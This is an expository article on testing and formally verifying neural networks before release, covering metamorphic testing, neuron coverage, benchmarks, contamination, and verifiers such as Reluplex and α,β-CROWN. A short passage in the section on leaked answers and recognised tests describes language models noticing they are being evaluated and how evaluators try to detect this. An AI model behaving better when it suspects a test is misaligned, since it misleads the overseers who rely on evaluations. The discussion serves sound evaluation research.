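# Testing and formally verifying machine learning systems before deployment

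## What is checked before release, and what tests and benchmarks show

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its developers choose a structure, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished system follows, so developers cannot read through those rules to find mistakes before release and have to use other methods.

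*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey for practitioners, divides the life of an AI system into data preparation, algorithm design, development, deployment and management. It lists four kinds of check under development. In functional testing, developers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. In performance benchmarking, they score it on a standard dataset. In simulation, they let it act in an artificial world. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that it has a stated property. Formal verification appears in the survey's table for the development stage, but the text on that stage covers only the other three checks. The survey discusses formal verification briefly under robustness.

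Most of the systems in this literature are neural networks. In its simplest form a network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero:

layer(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Each entry of the result is the output of one neuron. The last layer usually has no ReLU and gives one score for each possible answer. The network's decision is the answer with the highest score.

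Checking a network requires a specification, which states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs. For example, a grey-scale image of a handwritten 7 might have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. A specification might require the answer "7" for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. An image within that range that the network classifies as a 2 is a counterexample. If there are no counterexamples, the network is locally robust at this image. Testing every image in the range is infeasible, because even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784, or about 10^236, images.

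### Functional testing without an answer key

A test oracle is whatever provides the correct output for a test input. Someone testing a payroll program can calculate what an employee should be paid and compare that with the program's output, but learned systems often lack an oracle. The usual one is a person who labels each input by hand, which is slow and sometimes barely possible. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware, where even a security professional has trouble judging whether a file is malicious without running it.

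Testers can use templates to check language systems. For a system that sorts reviews into positive and negative, a tester can generate hundreds of sentences by filling in the blank in "I did not enjoy the [thing]". All of them are negative, so a person only has to choose the label once. Li and colleagues call the method intuitive but effective, though it can only reveal faults in the kinds of sentence that somebody has written a template for.

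A metamorphic test doesn't need labels. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks that the system's output changes accordingly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain the idea with the sine function in *DeepRoad* (2018). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check whether a program's results for 1.3 and −1.3 satisfy sin(−x) = −sin(x). If they don't, the program has a bug.

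Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeepRoad, tests networks that turn a picture from a car's front camera into a steering angle. The road bends the same way in sun and in rain, so the angle should stay roughly the same when only the weather changes. An earlier tool, DeepTest, imitated rain by drawing lines over the picture, which looks little like what a wet camera records. DeepRoad instead converts the whole scene. An encoder network turns a sunny frame into a list of numbers that describes its content, and a generator network turns that list into a rainy picture of the same road. During training, another network learns to distinguish real rainy frames from generated ones, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic pictures. Training also penalizes differences between an original frame and the same frame after it has been converted to rain and back. The two sets of training images need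 not show the same roads. Zhang and colleagues took the sunny frames from a public driving dataset and the rain and snow from YouTube videos.

The test then compares two steering angles. If i is the original frame and τ(i) its rainy version, the frame counts as an inconsistency when

|network(i) − network(τ(i))| > ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the tester sets. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, a network that steers 2 degrees left in the sun and 9 degrees left in the rain fails. Across three publicly released driving networks, Zhang and colleagues found thousands of such inconsistencies.

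It is harder to say how many of these inconsistencies are faults. The test measures consistency, so a network that steers off the road in both kinds of weather passes. An inconsistency can also come from a badly converted image, and newer image generators have not eliminated that problem. In *AutoMT* (2025), users rated 118 generated driving scenes for realism and judged one, with an added roadside light, to be blurry and unnaturally smooth.

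Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several methods by whether they raised an alarm before a crash in recorded simulator drives. Of 196 crashes, DeepRoad predicted 44, and a method using snow scenes from the image generator Stable Diffusion predicted 141. The comparison included far fewer crash-free cases for the Stable Diffusion method, which raised a false alarm in 15 per cent of them (72 of 480), against 6 per cent for DeepRoad (250 of 3,901).

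### Neuron coverage and the faults it was meant to find

Templates and metamorphic tests supply answers, but testers still need a way to choose inputs and decide when to stop. For ordinary software, they often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. This measure is useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs every line. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to reach 100 per cent code coverage in all fifteen networks they examined.

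They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t:

coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with output(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of all neurons),

where T is the set of test inputs. (The formula in the paper has "for all x", but the text makes the meaning clear.) Consider a network with five neurons and a threshold of 0.5. A first image produces the outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which activates the first and fourth neurons, so coverage is 2/5. A second image produces 0.8, 0, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. It adds the third neuron, and coverage rises to 3/5. With a threshold of 0, the same two images would already cover all five neurons, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold.

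DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around this measure, also had its own way round the oracle problem. It takes several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree, since at least one of them is then likely to be wrong. The search starts from an image that all the networks put in the same class c, and changes it step by step to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x).

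Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, j is one network picked at random, and fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first two terms drive network j's prediction away from the others', the third raises coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms. Constraints keep the images plausible, for example by allowing only uniform changes in brightness.

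In 2017, Pei and colleagues' search produced between 789 and 2,000 disagreements from 2,000 starting inputs per network. In one of them, a driving network that had correctly steered left turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. In three runs on handwritten digits, they also compared the search with and without its coverage term, and the results bear on the later dispute. With the term, the search found fewer images each time (776 instead of 871 in the first run), but the images lay further from their starting points. Pei and colleagues read this as a gain in variety, with fewer repeats of the same underlying fault.

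Others doubted that coverage had much to do with the faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the earlier successes more to the search for adversarial inputs than to high coverage. In the largest early test of the question, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues started from two standard adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for a small change to an input that makes the network's answer wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the network's error as far as it can while keeping the change within a fixed size. The other attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest possible change. They added a term to each attack to spread activity more evenly over a layer's neurons and so raise coverage.

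Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each and tested whether suites with higher coverage fooled the network more often. Across 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, coverage and attack success had a strong positive correlation in 2 and a negative correlation in 33. The design partly explains this, because the attacks were set up to raise coverage as well as fool the network, and pursuing one aim limited the other. Their average success fell from 65 per cent without the term rewarding coverage to 35 per cent at its highest weight. The suites that DeepXplore itself generates are therefore a useful check, and they showed no strong positive correlation either. Many of the driving images from DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned completely white but kept their original labels, even though a blank image gives a driver no way to determine the steering angle.

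Another experiment helps to explain why maximising coverage goes wrong. The researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. The network then classified 45 per cent of them as an 8, the digit whose unaltered images activate the most neurons. Coverage also does not account for combinations of neurons. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single picture containing both covers both neurons, so the tester has no reason to try a stop sign on an empty road. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using coverage as the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

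Researchers have defended neuron coverage in several ways. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) restates the basic argument that neuron states rarely produced by ordinary inputs are more likely to accompany errors on unusual inputs. Another argument is that experiments using only adversarial examples may understate the measure's usefulness. In *NPC* (2022), plain neuron coverage rose with the share of natural errors (ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong) in a test suite of constant size, but it did not always rise with the share of adversarial examples.

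In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), Yuan and colleagues agreed that plain neuron coverage fails to track faults. They proposed a replacement, NLC, based on how widely the neurons' outputs in a layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that adding tests can lower NLC. If two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100; add two more with +5 and −5 and it drops to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting only inputs that increase the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

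The same critics argue that a suite made up entirely of rare edge cases can reveal many faults and still leave most of the network's ordinary behaviour untested. A weak correlation between coverage and faults means that a high coverage figure is not good evidence that few faults remain. If the critics are right, though, the weak correlation does not by itself discredit coverage, because the two measure different things.

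Evidence from language models fits this reading. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, though the largest had about 7 billion parameters. They added slightly altered texts to a set of correctly classified ones, and compared alterations that changed the model's answer with similar alterations that did not. If coverage responds to errors, the texts that changed the answer should raise it more, but the difference was about 0.3 per cent. The measures did respond to new inputs, and in most configurations they gave higher values to test sets that were more varied (26 of 33) or had a better balance of categories (30 of 33). Testers can reasonably use coverage to notice that a test set is narrow, but it adds very little as a way of finding errors.

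### Benchmarks and attack suites

The most common benchmark figure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples that the developers kept out of training. If the examples are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, a score of 98 per cent on 10,000 of them has a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points. But held-out accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs. In experiments by Pei and colleagues, one digit-recognition network had a held-out accuracy of 98.59 per cent, yet a search from 2,000 starting images produced 1,968 disagreements between it and two related networks. Both results can hold because inputs that cause errors can be rare among the digits people actually write and still lie close to almost every one of them.

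Developers measure robustness by running attacks on the benchmark images. Results from a single attack are unreliable because a network that resists one attack may still be fooled by another, so researchers have assembled standard suites. The best known, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn: two refined versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), one that looks for the nearest point at which the network's decision changes, and one that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

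Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper estimate, because an attack can miss changes that would alter the network's decision. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and a first attack breaks 30 of them, leaving a robust accuracy of 60 per cent. If a second attack breaks 10 more, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Further attacks can lower it but not raise it, so the true value is at most 50 per cent, and testing alone cannot show how much lower it is. The same problem arises with a single image. Let r be the size of the smallest change that alters the network's decision on that image. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.08 proves that r is at most 0.08, but a failed attack at that size does not prove that r is larger, since the search may have missed a counterexample. Establishing a lower limit on r requires a proof that no change below that limit alters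 the decision.

Fairness benchmarks have a different weakness, because the result depends on which definition of fairness the developer picks. Li and colleagues describe criteria that relate a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, to the system's outcomes and, where they are known, to the true labels. For example, suppose a lending system assesses two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. If the system approves exactly those applicants, it treats the groups equally by one common metric, the approval rate among people who would repay, which is 100 per cent in both groups. But the approval rate among all applicants, another metric, differs by 20 percentage points. Further testing can't settle which metric is right, so someone has to choose one as part of the specification before the score can be interpreted.

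### Leaked answers and recognised tests

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can inflate benchmark scores, particularly for language models. Held-out accuracy estimates performance on new inputs only if the held-out examples are new to the system. Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where popular benchmark questions circulate with their answers, so a model may recall an answer without being able to solve the problem. Developers can search the training data for copies of the test questions, but string matching misses paraphrases and translations. They can also write new questions and keep them private.

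A metamorphic test can also help show whether a model has memorized arithmetic problems from a benchmark. Testers change the names and numbers in each problem, work out the new answers, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. A large drop on the new version suggests memorization, but the new numbers may simply make the problems harder.

The second problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model misuses a password it finds. Such a test estimates how often the model misbehaves in situations that look like tests, but the developer wants to know how often it will misbehave in use. If these rates differ, adding test scenarios will not help, because they all measure the first rate. Training that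 rewards good conduct in recognisable kinds of scenario could be enough to cause this difference, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

Evaluators can read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may detect signs of a test without writing anything about them. They can also build scenarios from records of real use, or run the same scenario with and without its artificial details and compare the model's behavior. A difference shows that those details affected its behavior. If there is no difference, the model may still be reacting to another sign of testing in both versions.

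## How Reluplex and α,β-CROWN prove properties of a network

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and searches for a counterexample. An attack does the same, but a verifier also keeps track of which inputs it has ruled out. If it rules out the whole specified range, it has proved that the property holds for every input in that range.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A fast, sound verifier can be very useful even if it sometimes answers "unknown", though one that always does so is useless. Reluplex and α,β-CROWN are both sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors on real computers can break these guarantees.

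Without ReLUs, a network would be a single linear function, and finding its largest value over a range of inputs would be easy. A ReLU is either active, when it passes on a positive input unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs 0. If a verifier fixes every ReLU in one of these states, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve those quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

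### Reluplex

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts by giving every variable a value, even if some values break their limits, and then repairs the violations one at a time. Each repair also changes other variables so that the equations still hold, which can create new violations to repair.

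The search ends with a solution when every variable is within its limits. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction needed, the search ends with a proof that no solution exists. Suppose y = a + b, where a and b can be at most 1 and y must be at least 3. When a and b are both 1, y is only 2 and neither a nor b can increase, so there is no solution.

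Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after. The second should equal max(0, first), but Reluplex allows the pair to violate this temporarily, just as simplex allows variables to be outside their bounds. It repairs the pair later by changing one of the two values.

The paper's small example has one input x, two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. Reluplex checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts by setting every variable to 0.

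| Repair | x | First neuron, before and after ReLU | Second neuron, before and after ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Raise the output to 0.5, and the first neuron's output with it | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make the first neuron's pair agree | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make x match the first neuron | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make the second neuron's input equal −x | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

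All the equations and both ReLUs now hold, so an input of 0.5 is a solution. The network outputs |x| for an input x, although Katz and colleagues describe its output as always identical to its input. The two differ only when x is negative (an input of −1 gives 1). The question only concerns inputs from 0 to 1, so the solution is still correct.

Repairing one pair sometimes keeps breaking another, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits the ReLU when the count reaches five, a threshold chosen by experiment. The split creates two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive, and the ReLU is linear in each. The method is complete because, at worst, Reluplex splits every ReLU and simplex solves each of the resulting linear problems.

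Reluplex also uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable. If the lower limit on a neuron's value before the ReLU is positive, the neuron is always active and needs no split. In the aircraft networks described below, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex works out which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

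### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five outputs, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

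Because the inputs are physical quantities, people can write meaningful specifications for them. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one, for a total of 171 combinations of network and property. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The listed running times add up to about 244 hours.

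Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the same property, which was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the specification was at fault. The remaining counterexample was a real error. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network should have either repeated that advice or reported "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

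Running time depended heavily on the range of inputs. Proving the property about the approaching intruder, which covers a small region, took about 11 minutes per network. Proving that one network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away took 50 hours. The solver timed out when trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, a property that covers nearly all possible inputs.

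Unlike attacks, Reluplex can also give a lower limit on r, the smallest change to an input that alters a network's decision. At one test point, it found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the decision and proved that no change of up to 0.025 did, so r lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties, with a four-hour limit per property. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three in a second each but timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. All eight properties had a solution, so the comparison measured how quickly the programs find one but did not test how well they prove that none exists.

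### Bounding the output with intervals and lines

α,β-CROWN relies on bound propagation: it computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in the range. If the limit on the final output is within what the specification allows, the property holds. The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1.

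The property to prove is that f(x) is at most 1.5. It is true because f rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and then falls back to 0. A plot would show this, but nobody can plot a network with 784 inputs.

The simplest method calculates an interval that contains each neuron's possible outputs. As x goes from −1 to 1, x + 1 goes from 0 to 2, so ReLU(x + 1) is between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1. This gives f an upper bound of 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the property. No input reaches this bound, because the first neuron is 2 only when x = 1 and the second is 0 only when x is zero or negative. The bound is too high because the method ignores the fact that both neurons have the same input.

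Linear bounds keep x in the formula. The first neuron is always active over this range, so ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The second neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative, so the verifier encloses its ReLU between two straight lines. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Since f subtracts the second neuron's output, an upper limit on f requires the lower line:

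f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − 2αx = 1 + (1 − 2α)x.

The largest value of the right-hand side for x from −1 to 1 is 1 + |1 − 2α|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives 2, no better than intervals, but a slope of 0.5 gives 1 and proves the property.

In a deeper network the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the number that multiplies it. Then it substitutes the formula for the layer before and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. The result has the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c. If each input may differ from its original value x̂ᵢ by at most ε, the largest value of this expression is

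a₁x̂₁ + … + aₙx̂ₙ + c + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

The lines depend on each neuron's lower and upper limits, l and u, which the verifier finds the same way by treating that neuron as the output.

The original method, CROWN, sets the slopes by a simple rule. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tuned them by gradient steps instead, a method now called α-CROWN. In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.2 lowers the limit from 2 to 1.6, and raising it to 0.4 lowers the limit to 1.2, which is low enough. The search does not need to reach the best slope, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit.

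Most earlier verifiers of this kind used a linear programming (LP) solver, which finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. An LP solver can apply both ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x at once, and it also gets 1 in the example. In larger networks, Xu and colleagues found that tuned slopes could give tighter limits than LP. Tuning the slopes in early layers also improves l and u for later neurons, whereas the LP solver has to treat l and u as fixed.

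### Splitting a neuron and enforcing the split

When the tuned limits are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and computes a new limit for each. It keeps splitting any case whose limit is too high, and it has proved the property once the limit is low enough in every case.

Suppose the slope in the example had stayed at 0, giving a limit of 2, and the verifier now splits the second neuron at x = 0. In the active case ReLU(x) = x, so f(x) = 1 − x. In the inactive case ReLU(x) = 0, so f(x) = x + 1. Both formulas are exact, but ordinary bound propagation still takes their largest values over the whole range from −1 to 1. The active case gives 2 at x = −1, where the neuron is actually inactive, and the inactive case gives 2 at x = 1, where the neuron is actually active.

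With only one input, the verifier could simply cut the range in half. In a deep network, the inputs that make a particular neuron active can form a complicated region, and there is no simple way to cut the range along its edge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, enforced the split with a multiplier β instead. In the active case x is at least 0, so βx is also at least 0 for any β ≥ 0. Adding it to an upper limit keeps the limit valid for every input in the case:

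f(x) ≤ 1 − x + βx = 1 + (β − 1)x.

Over the whole range, the largest value of the right-hand side is 1 + |β − 1|. With β = 0 this is still 2, but β = 1 lowers it to 1. In the inactive case the verifier adds −βx, and β = 1 again gives 1. Both bounds are below 1.5, which proves the property.

In a large network, each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the verifier tunes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so stopping early cannot produce a false proof.

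The multipliers also solve a problem with completeness. Splits can contradict each other, for example by requiring both x ≥ 0 and x + 0.5 < 0. Xu and colleagues showed that bound propagation without multipliers can miss such contradictions and fail to settle the property even after splitting every neuron, so their verifier occasionally had to call an LP solver. With multipliers, the verifier can add βx − β(x + 0.5) = −0.5β to the limit. As β grows, the limit falls indefinitely, which shows that the case contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that their method is complete for ReLU networks, but they could not guarantee completeness for activation functions that are not piecewise linear.

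### Why the method suits GPUs

LP solvers are hard to run efficiently on GPUs, processors that do many similar calculations at once. Bound propagation, like running or training a network, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so GPUs handle it well. A verifier can also compute the limits for many cases together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the library behind α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

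Wang and colleagues compared their verifier with an earlier one that solved a linear program for each case. Both used the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, the earlier verifier took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 cases per property and left 36 per cent of the properties unsolved after an hour. The new one took 226 seconds, examined about 510,000 cases and left 6 per cent unsolved. The earlier verifier's results came from its developers' own experiments, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap.

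A comparison with Xu and colleagues' verifier, which also ran on a GPU and used the same splitting rule, shows the effect of the multipliers more clearly. On a deeper classifier, the average number of cases fell from 2,455 to 205, and the average time fell from 106 seconds to 6 seconds.

The limits are useful even if the verifier stops before settling every case. On one digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, Wang and colleagues proved local robustness for 70.5 per cent of 200 test images, compared with only 1 per cent for CROWN without tuning or splitting. The classifier still labelled 76.5 per cent of the images correctly under a PGD attack, so its true robust accuracy on those images is between 70.5 and 76.5 per cent.

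### Choosing splits, adding cuts and shrinking the range

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, also uses branch and bound, so some improvements help both kinds of verifier. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues made each verifier test several splits, and further splits after them, before choosing one. This takes extra time, so they did it only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects the most cases. Marabou and α,β-CROWN both became faster and solved up to 57 per cent more problems.

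Other additions tighten the limits. A verifier can describe an unstable ReLU with a switch that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. To make the problem easier, verifiers let the switch take any value in between, but this also admits combinations that the real network can never produce. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes some of these combinations without removing any that the network can produce. For example, if two neurons can never be active together, their switches must add to at most 1, which rules out setting both to 0.8.

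*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), introduced a way to include such inequalities in bound propagation. A conventional solver generates them on the CPU while the GPU works through the cases. On one hard benchmark, the resulting verifier solved twice as many problems as the best tool of the previous year. Cutting planes remain part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

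Another addition shrinks the range of inputs the verifier still has to consider. With a slope of 0, the linear bound in the example was f(x) ≤ 1 + x. In a counterexample, f(x) would be above 1.5, so x would have to be above 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the second neuron is always active and f(x) = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. So no counterexample exists, and the verifier has proved the property without tuning a slope or splitting a neuron.

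*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea throughout the search, using both the condition for a counterexample and the conditions that splits impose. In a large network these conditions involve many inputs at once, so the quicker version of the method shrinks the range to the smallest box it can prove contains every remaining candidate. It then updates the limits on the neurons using linear formulas it has already computed. For one network this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation. On some benchmarks the method reduced the number of cases by up to 96 per cent.

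## How large a network can be verified, and what a proof leaves out

Tighter limits and better splits reduce the number of cases a verifier has to examine, but in the worst case that number still grows exponentially. Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it once. But a method that could quickly determine whether any given network has a counterexample would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

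Verification is linked to those problems because logic puzzles can be turned into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. If the network has one such neuron for each clause, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when every clause holds.

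Inputs such as 0.5 could make the first output 0 without giving a valid solution to the puzzle, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether both outputs can be 0 at once can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

If the bounds leave n ReLUs undecided, there are up to 2^n cases to check. On a small image classifier, Wang and colleagues' verifier checked about 2,300 cases a second. At that rate, 20 undecided ReLUs would take at most 8 minutes, 30 would take up to 5 days and 40 up to 15 years. Verifiers can handle networks with far more undecided ReLUs only because they usually settle most cases after a few splits.

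### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, is the best measure of what verifiers can do in practice. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing raises a tool's expected points only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. On each benchmark, which is a set of related tasks, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points.

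In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of 2,400 and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks. It had also won the two previous competitions, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

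Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, ahead of PyRAT in third place with 1,813.6. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation and slope tuning, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that the developers describe as "maybe new".

The results on six benchmarks show how little the size of a network says about its difficulty:

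| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Decided by α,β-CROWN | Decided by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
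| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 111 of 200 |

The aircraft networks that Reluplex spent days on are now an easy benchmark. Three tools decided every task within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often needed about 2 seconds.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can divide the input range into small boxes and check each one. Dividing each of the five aircraft inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a GPU can handle easily. Halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would give 2^3072 boxes, too many to check. This is why lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters are easier to verify than a transformer a thousandth of that size.

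VGGNet16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in less than 27 seconds each, while the other three took about 18 minutes each. By the time *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* was published in 2021, verifiers that rely on bounds and may return "unknown" had already handled networks with up to a million neurons.

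The number of undecided ReLUs matters even when the network's function stays the same. Suppose a neuron's input z is always between 1 and 3, so that the neuron is always active and simply outputs z. A developer could replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z but contains two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive. A tool called ReluSplitter makes existing networks harder to verify in this general way, by destabilising neurons without changing what the network computes. On a benchmark that mixes such networks with their originals, α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties. SuperSimple, a baseline that uses tuned bounds but never splits, proved 28.

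Some operations are harder to verify than ReLUs. A transformer multiplies computed values by each other and uses the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions. Neither operation consists of a few straight pieces, so splitting makes the bounds tighter but never exact. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The specifications let each colour value change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The benchmark leaves out images that a simple bound method can verify, so α,β-CROWN's success rate of 61.5 per cent is for the more difficult ones. The traffic-sign networks, many of whose values can only be +1 or −1, are even harder to verify. The tools found counterexamples for these networks but did not prove any properties.

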